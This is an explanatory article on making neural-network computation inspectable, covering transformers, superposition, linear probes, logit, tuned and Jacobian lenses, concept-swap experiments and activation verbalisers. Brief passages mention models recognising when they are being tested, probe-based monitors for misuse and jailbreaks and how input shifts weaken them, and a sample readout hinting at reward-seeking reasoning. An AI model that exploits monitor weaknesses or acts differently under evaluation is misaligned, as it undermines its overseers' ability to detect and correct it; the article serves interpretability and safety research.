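# Transparency of Deep Neural Inference: Exposing Intermediate Computations to Human Inspection

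## What a deep network computes between input and output

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers design a training procedure that sets the numbers the network stores for these operations, rather than choosing each number themselves. Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of these numbers, along with every intermediate result for any input, but making sense of the printout is much harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what these systems can do and what people understand of how they do it, and warns that it may widen as the systems grow. Several lines of research try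 to close this gap by opening the intermediate steps to human inspection.

### The forward pass

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers called a vector, by a table of learned numbers called weights, usually adds a constant, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max{0, z}, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting vector is the layer's activation, and its entries are called units or neurons. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

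Without the nonlinear function, a stack of a hundred layers could compute only what one layer could, because a linear map followed by another linear map is itself a linear map.

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, one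 block of a transformer does this to the stream h:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. Several heads work in parallel, and each computes three short vectors at every position, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses those weights to average the values. It then applies a linear map to the average and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. The stream at the word "it" can therefore hold information about the noun that "it" refers to, several words back.

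The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It maps the stream's vector to a wider layer, typically four times as wide, applies the nonlinear function there, and maps the result back to the original width. Barez and colleagues associate the MLP with transforming what the stream already holds and with recalling facts. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, alternates attention layers and MLPs through 96 blocks.

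The unembedding, a fixed matrix at the end of the network, turns the last residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model's software picks a token based on these scores, appends it to the text and runs the next forward pass. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer the prediction can be read directly from it. Elhage and colleagues isolated the two ends by considering a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so anything beyond word pairs has to come from the layers in between.

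Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. This makes inspection easier, because one can examine what each part contributed. But the stream is also crowded. By one count, the MLPs in the first half of a 50-layer transformer have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of their results have to pass through it.

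### A network small enough to read

The exclusive-or function, XOR, returns 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No linear formula a·x1 + b·x2 + c computes it: the input (0, 0) forces c to be 0, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then force a and b to be 1, and the formula gives 2 for (1, 1). A hidden layer of two ReLU units is enough, which has made XOR a stock teaching case. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, a set of course slides, follow the version in the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. One set of weights that works is

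h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Each unit has a plain meaning. h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 is 1 only when both are on. The output is the count, minus two if both are on. A person can hold that computation in mind and check it on all four input combinations.

Someone could instead record the hidden layer as g1 = h1 + h2 and g2 = h1 − h2. Solving for h1 and h2 and substituting them gives y = −0.5·g1 + 1.5·g2, which produces the same outputs as before.

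| Inputs (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | g1 | g2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

g1 takes the values 0, 1 and 3, which is the count of active inputs plus an extra one if both are active. No short phrase covers it. g2 happens to come out readable, since it is 1 whenever at least one input is on, though no unit of the original network had that meaning. Most recodings are not so lucky. Take r1 = 0.8·h1 + 0.6·h2 and r2 = −0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2, with output y = −0.4·r1 − 2.2·r2. The hidden layer now holds (0, 0) when no input is on, (0.8, −0.6) when one is, and (2.2, −0.4) when both are. The answers are still right, and neither coordinate states one plain fact any more.

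All the numbers in a network can be visible while the computation stays unreadable, because the same computation can be written in many different coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that multiplying a vector by any invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by the inverse of M, gives an identical model with totally different coordinates. A hidden layer is partly protected because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the coordinates before the ReLU would change the outputs. The paper calls such coordinates a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since rotating it along with every matrix that touches it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect any single entry of the stream to mean anything on its own.

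### Features and superposition

Instead of single coordinates, most researchers use features as the unit of analysis. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input or of the computation. In the XOR network's hidden layer, for example, the direction (1, −1) represents "at least one input is on", although neither h1 nor h2 represents this alone.

"Feature" is hard to define, and the toy-model paper considers three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because a blend of "cat" and "car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second, a property that people understand, is too narrow because it would exclude an unfamiliar chemical structure discovered by a protein-folding model. The paper leans towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but notes that this definition is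 slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. They require a feature's activation to predict the presence of a concept and also to affect what the model does in response.

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that features are directions. It holds that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature on the present input, so one can measure a feature with a dot product and strengthen it by adding more of its direction. One reason to expect this is that networks consist mostly of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly stored property in a single step. The best-known evidence comes from arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But Barez and colleagues list many counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting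 subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the storing of more features than that, at the price of some overlap. The smallest picture is three features in two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

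v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (−0.5, 0.87), v3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, leaving the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and measuring along either of their directions gives only 0.5. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero. The scheme therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The first neuron's activation is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for either of the others. Because it responds to three unrelated features, it is called polysemantic.

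Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement, and others like it, in small networks trained on artificial data. They define the share of a dimension that a feature occupies as the squared length of its vector, divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, itself included. Each feature in the triangle occupies 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension, so the three together fill the two available dimensions. In another run, a network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. Larger spaces can fit far more features per dimension, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number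 of dimensions.

It is less certain how far this applies to large language models. The researchers who found the tidy geometry thought it was probably due in part to the toy setting. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons are common in real models but do not prove superposition, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. If superposition does occur at scale, it makes the weights harder to interpret as well as the activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard the resulting interference as a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model in general.

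### What "transparent" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called models interpretable without saying in what sense, and distinguished three possible meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person given the input and the parameters can work through every calculation leading to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but Lipton wrote that there was no such guarantee for deep networks.

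Later writers have used these terms differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton's scheme but uses algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Every network with public weights would meet that definition. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) ranks the three so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. A person can work through the XOR network written in r1 and r2 by hand in a minute, but its hidden units still have no intuitive explanation.

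A person can't simulate a large network, so attempts to inspect one mostly aim for decomposability, in as much of the computation as the method can handle. Simple models aren't automatically decomposable either. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The weight looks self-explanatory, but a reader could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

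Methods also differ in timing. Some inspect a network after training, and others constrain it beforehand so that people can follow its steps. Lipton used "post-hoc" for explanations that may be useful without showing how the model works, such as a caption or a similar past case. Much of the later work on trained networks is post-hoc in the literal sense that it comes after training, but it does try to explain how the networks work.

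An explanation can also sound right and be wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model was trained to explain the strategy in words. The second model was rewarded for producing explanations similar to those of human players, so its explanations could be plausible and still misdescribe the first model's decisions. Faithfulness is the degree to which a readout, meaning any human-readable output of an inspection method, describes what the network actually computes and uses. A readout can describe a network's behaviour correctly without showing how the network produces it. For example, "The network returns 1 when the inputs differ" is true of the XOR network, but it is equally true of a table of four stored answers.

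Knowing what information an activation contains may not reveal how the network uses it. Suppose the XOR network had a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), with an outgoing weight of zero. Anyone examining the hidden layer could recover x1 perfectly from h3, but the output would not depend on h3. To test whether a network uses the information in an activation, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change the activation during the forward pass and observe the effect on the output. Altering h3 does not change the output. Setting h2 to 0 on the input (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 2, so the output depends on h2 for that input. The same intervention has no effect on (0, 1) because h2 is already 0.

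Interventions need careful interpretation. The altered network was in the state h1 = 2, h2 = 0, which no binary input produces, and it gave an answer it never gives in ordinary use. Activation patching, which takes the replacement value from a run on a different input, does not by itself prevent this, because h2 is 0 on the input (0, 1) and patching in that value would produce the same state. Barez and colleagues also stress that claiming an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have identified the mechanism, since other pathways may contribute to the same result.

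Researchers disagree about how to make inference inspectable. Some read selected internal states, checking for particular properties or converting activations into lists of words, and newer methods use a language model to describe those states in sentences. More ambitious programmes try to reverse-engineer the whole computation, often by first splitting activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. Other researchers prefer to build networks whose steps are readable from the start, for example by forcing every prediction through a layer of named concepts, or to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, as a chain of thought. Still others argue that testing behaviour is better and that the internals need not be inspected. They disagree about how much transparency reduces performance, whether the readouts are faithful and how much of the computation they cover, and whether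 inspection finds anything that testing would have missed.

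## Reading selected internal states with probes and vocabulary lenses

The most modest way to inspect a trained network is to leave it unchanged, ask one specific question about its activations, and judge the tool by whether the answer is useful. The best-known advocates of this pragmatic approach are Neel Nanda and his interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. They now pick problems that they think matter for making advanced AI go well, and they measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means first trying prompting, steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations during inference), probing or reading the chain of thought,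 and designing something more complicated only when these have failed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this way.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet (the model's recognition that someone is testing it), in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

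One reason to read selected internal states is that the results are easier to check than a claim to have explained a whole network. Researchers can test a probe on new examples to see whether it detects the property it should. The drawback is that they must first think of a property to look for, so a probe for deception won't reveal a property that nobody thought to label.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from an activation. The standard kind is linear. For a yes-or-no property it computes

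p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a learned vector of the same length, b is a learned number, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. For example, if w·h + b is 2, p is 0.88. To train the probe, the researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. The network's weights stay fixed. Since w is a single direction, a linear probe succeeds only when the layer represents the property along one direction, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts for features.

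*Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) used probes to compare the layers of an image-recognition network. A separate linear classifier was attached to each layer and trained to predict the image's class, without its training affecting the network. The probes' error fell steadily with depth because the network gradually rearranged its representation of the images so that a flat boundary could separate the classes. The deeper layers can't have gained information about the image, since the network computes each layer from what came before it.

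According to Barez and colleagues, probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and built a large catalogue of what activations contain, from syntactic categories and semantic roles to sentence length. But a high probe score is hard to interpret, because the probe itself may have learned the task, using little more from the activation than the identity of the word.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network or the probe's own training. They gave every word a random label, so that "cat" might always belong to class 7 and "run" to class 3. The language model could not have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them during its own training. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.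 If a probe reaches 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its selectivity is five points, and the 95% is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a language model from 2018. Probes on its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective, so which layer appears to represent parts of speech better depends on the measure used.

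Selectivity still leaves open whether the network uses the information, unlike the idle third unit in the XOR network. Yanai Elazar and colleagues addressed this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by deleting what a probe can read. They trained a linear classifier for a property and removed its direction from the activation:

h ← h − (w·h / w·w) w

They repeated both steps until no linear classifier could recover the property. Then they let the model, BERT, finish its forward pass and measured how much its word predictions changed. How easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much BERT depended on it. However, a deleted direction that carries part of speech may also carry correlated information, and losing either could cause the change in predictions.

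For a monitor, though, it may not matter whether the network uses the information, because the monitor only has to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. A linear probe does this with one dot product on numbers the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies probes that detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed probes deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifier models to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Such monitors are vulnerable to changes in their inputs. The DeepMind researchers found that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs shifted from short to long, and they had to change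 both the design and the training data.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens needs no labels and no question prepared in advance. It turns an activation into a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary, and a person reads the top of the list. The simplest version is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist published in 2020. It applies the model's own final step to an intermediate activation:

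softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding and norm is the model's final normalisation. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. This works well in later layers, where the stream already resembles its final form. In earlier layers the model stores information along different directions, so decoding with W_U often produces gibberish.

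Nora Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for the difference with the tuned lens in 2023. It inserts a learned linear map A and a learned constant vector b at each layer:

softmax(W_U norm(A·h + b))

Training adjusts A and b to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction, so the tuned lens is good at anticipating the output. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) mention in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the path of the lens's predictions through the layers can also help detect malicious inputs.

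The same training makes the tuned lens less suitable for finding intermediate steps. If an early activation contains any clue to the final answer, training rewards the lens for reporting that answer immediately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows this on a prompt whose unspoken steps are "color" and "Mars" and whose answer is "red". On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens found "Mars", but before layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's linear map did almost nothing, and its advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input.

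### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a different correction in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a way to look for what an activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text.

Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The remaining layers carry this change forward, and the final stream at position t′ shifts by approximately K·δ, where K is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian:

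K = ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The entry in row i and column j gives how much entry i of the final stream changes per unit change in entry j of h. Multiplying the shift in the final stream by W_U then gives the approximate change in every word's score, ignoring normalisation.

This matrix belongs to a single prompt and a single pair of positions. It mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with the particular use of that concept in the prompt. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged K over source positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each:

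J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

They then applied the averaged matrix to the activation itself:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ·h))

This last step is an approximation, because a derivative describes the effect of small changes and h as a whole isn't small. An average also cannot exactly reproduce what the later layers do on any one prompt.

Each block adds its output to the stream, so its Jacobian at a single position is I + A, where I is the identity matrix and A is the derivative of the block's own output. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of all the remaining blocks at that position is the product of these factors. The logit lens amounts to setting every A to zero. Close to the output, only a few factors remain, so the two lenses nearly agree, but they diverge in earlier layers.

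A stream with two entries, ignoring normalisation, shows the difference between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Let h = (1, 0), and let the unembedding assign "cat" the vector (1, 0) and "dog" the vector (0, 1). Suppose the later layers rotate the stream by a quarter turn, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The logit lens compares h directly with the two word vectors and returns "cat". The Jacobian J of a rotation is the rotation itself, so J·h = (0, 1) and the Jacobian lens returns "dog", which matches the model's output.

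The J-lens also assigns each word a direction at each layer. The word's score before normalisation is u·(J·h), where u is the word's row in W_U. This equals (Jᵀu)·h, so the direction is Jᵀu. In the example, the direction for "dog" at the earlier layer is (1, 0). *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the version with normalisation, JᵀΓᵀu, where Γ contains the learned scaling factors of the model's final normalisation.

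Because the vocabulary has more words than the stream has dimensions, a researcher could rebuild an activation from these word directions in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually up to 25, each with a positive weight. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. An activation's J-space part is the nearest point in that set, and the rest of the activation lies outside it. They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, adding a word direction beyond that typically improved the reconstruction no more than adding a random direction did. After subtracting what random directions explained, the J-space part accounted for at most about 10% of the activations' variance.

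The J-lens recovered known unspoken steps more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength because they designed the J-lens to find the intermediate information the model uses to produce its output.

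### Changing the unspoken step

A word at the top of a list may be only a by-product of the computation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another during the forward pass. They measured how much of two word directions the activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. For example, an activation of 3·v_spider + 0.5·v_ant + rest becomes 0.5·v_spider + 3·v_ant + rest.

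One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The method also revealed words the model planned to use. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was visible in the J-lens before the second line began. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared in the J-lens before the model answered. Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese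 word for "long".

The researchers repeated the swap on 50 factual prompts that each needed one unstated step, picking the replacement at random from the same category. They counted a trial as a success only when the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model was using the concept before it had computed the answer. If the concept swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8", it would have changed the answer directly, and both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

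Given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 had to compute 21 and 42 to reach 49. All three numbers were absent from the J-lens in roughly the first third of the network, then rose together until they separated at about layer 71 on the 0 to 100 scale. 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 in the last few layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model depended on these values at the depths where the lens had shown them.

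In another experiment directly relevant to probes, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split this direction into a J-space part, which typically carried 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, about the same as swapping the word directions themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, even though it carried most of the variance.

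Even that 28% depended largely on the J-space. When the researchers held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values during the swap, the success rate fell to 6%. The remainder had worked mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept back into the J-space. A probe trained on the whole activation could easily rely on the part that hardly affects the answer, a problem that amnesic probing had found by a different method.

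The swaps do not always work. To test whether one concept serves many purposes, the researchers exchanged concepts such as "France" and "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions with different subjects, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words poorly. Failures tended to occur where the original concept was already weak in the lens. For number words, either the model calculates elsewhere or the directions for the words don't match the ones it uses for small numbers. The results fit both explanations.

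### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Much of a model's computation does not involve the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming their language, and asked it to do several tasks with each. They then replaced the language's name in the J-space with the name of another language. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage.

| Task | Before the swap | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
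|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | yes | yes |

The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but only the tasks in the first two rows depended on it. So a word that one task has been shown to depend on may also appear in the lens during a task that doesn't depend on it.

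A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke lines at about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. The same swap changed this answer to 65. When the model was asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The network had the count in all three cases, but the count appeared in the J-space only when the question required it.

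The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on the two-step factual questions fell almost to zero. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a passage. Translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps could hold what the J-space otherwise would.

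Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as automatic and the others as flexible. They admit that they cannot predict which kind a new task will be. They suggest that "automatic" could simply mean independent of the J-space, but then calling a task automatic would no longer explain why it bypasses the J-space.

### What the lens misses

A concept needs a single-token name to appear cleanly in a J-lens readout. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. The readout also doesn't show how the listed concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or several. Verbalisers, which describe an activation in sentences, can express these relations, but they take more compute and are more likely to add details that the activation doesn't contain.

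The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the averaged Jacobian fails to decode such content so far from the output. Even in the middle layers, some readouts make no sense to them.

Averaging also causes problems. Ostrow and colleagues found that, in four open models, the averaged Jacobian looked quite unlike the individual Jacobians that went into it. The "cat" and "dog" example shows how this can happen. If the later layers make a quarter turn in half of all contexts and do nothing in the other half, the average sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so "cat" and "dog" tie even though each context has a definite answer. If the other half instead make a quarter turn in the opposite direction, the average is zero and the lens detects nothing.

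For any direction v of length one, Ostrow and colleagues split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

‖J·v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The factor a is the average size of the effect on the final stream. The two ρ factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the effects agree, ρ_τ across later positions in the text and ρ_c across contexts. In the example, ρ_c is 0.71 in the first case and 0 in the second. The lens therefore favours content with a large and steady effect, such as the topic of a document, over content that changes from word to word, such as word type. Experiments on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences confirmed the predicted preferences.

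If this analysis is right, the averaging would suppress the model's grammatical bookkeeping whatever its role, which is another possible reason why it mostly lies outside the J-space. The J-space's small share of the variance would also be less informative, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the averaging selects can explain an arbitrarily small or large share. The swap results are harder to explain as a product of the method. The lens selects the "spider" direction for its effect on saying "spider", which doesn't guarantee that exchanging it for "ant" will change the model's answer from 8 to 6.

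*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses Stein's lemma to relate the J-lens to the best linear prediction of the output from the activation. Under this lemma, the average derivative of a function of a normally distributed input equals the slope of the least-squares fit, so a map built from causes is the same as one built from correlations. Ostrow and colleagues object to relying on the normal case because transformer activations contain extreme values that a normal distribution would almost never produce. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* does, however, work out how much the two maps differ when the input is not normally distributed.

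Anthropic released the code with *A global workspace in language models* (2026), along with an interactive demonstration on open models hosted by Neuronpedia, which lets others check the method. It also invited outside commentaries on topics including whether the J-space resembles conscious access in people. A week later *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied both lenses to Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top. This small example reproduces the earlier readout in a much smaller model than Claude, though a readout alone can't show that Gemma uses the concept.

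Models that reuse their layers need a different lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested Ouro and Huginn, which send the stream through the same layers several times. A lens aimed at the final state failed on both, and on Ouro it returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the ends of individual loops or groups of loops gave usable readouts, and interventions along their word directions changed the models' answers as predicted. An uninformative readout can therefore mean that the lens has the wrong target, even if it looks as though the model is computing nothing.

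Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the method to models that take images as well as text. The lens kept producing the same uninformative words for different pictures, so they subtracted the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs before applying it. They report that swapping the concepts they found could redirect answers to questions that require several steps of reasoning.

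In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) compared a probe with a lens on Minerva-7B, an open Italian and English model. They planted falsehoods in questions about 25 facts. Their linear probe detected truth with 77% accuracy at layer 10 of 32, but removing the probe's direction never restored a correct answer. Removing the J-lens direction of the planted false word restored 11 of the 25 correct answers, while removing a random direction or an unrelated word's direction restored none.

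Davide and Collovà take this as proof that what a probe can decode need not control what the model says. This agrees with earlier work on probes, but the comparison between the probe and the lens is uneven. The probe's direction separates true statements from false ones in general, so there is little reason to expect that deleting it would restore one particular fact. The lens direction belonged to the word that was crowding out the right answer. The plain unembedding direction for that word also worked in the later layers, which suggests that choosing the right word to remove mattered more than using the Jacobian.

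## Translating internal states into sentences

The main argument for verbalisers, language models that translate activations into sentences, is that people can read their output immediately. A lens produces a list of words that the reader must connect. Methods that split activations into features require even more work, because someone must study the inputs that activate a numbered feature to learn what it represents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), earlier tools taught the company's researchers a great deal, but only trained people could interpret the results.

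A sentence can also express things that no fixed list contains, such as "the user wants an odd number, but an even one earns the reward". Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that lenses, probes and feature dictionaries can only combine items they already contain.

The drawback is that a language model can write a fluent, plausible sentence about almost anything. Researchers have tried several ways to make the sentence reflect the activation, starting with methods that require no training.

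### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use the model as its own verbaliser. They run it on a source prompt and store one activation. Then they run it on a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "The largest city in x", overwrite the activation at x with the stored one, and let the model continue the text:

h̄(ℓ*, i*) ← f(h(ℓ, i))

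Here h is the stored activation from layer ℓ and position i, h̄ is the activation it overwrites in the second run, and f is an optional map between the two. If the stored activation came from "United States" and the model continues with "New York City", the model could recover that answer without seeing the rest of the source prompt. The logit lens is the special case in which the activation goes straight to the last layer.

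Another of their prompts listed three subjects with short descriptions and ended in a placeholder, so that the model would describe whatever they inserted. They inserted the activation of the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", taken from successive layers of Vicuna-13B, an open model. With activations from layers 1 and 2, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". With layer 4, it described a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort, with layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with layer 6 Diana herself, including her dates. The model had assembled the name from right to left, in early layers where vocabulary lenses mostly fail.

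Without any training, Patchscopes did significantly better than a linear probe on six of 12 sets of facts and significantly worse on one. It named a company's chief executive 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the probe. The comparison favors Patchscopes, because half of the sets had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe, and Patchscopes got credit if the answer appeared for any choice of layer in the second run.

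A deeper problem is that the layers after the insertion keep computing and can add information that the activation did not store, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. If the activation encodes only the company Microsoft, for example, those layers may supply the name of its chief executive.

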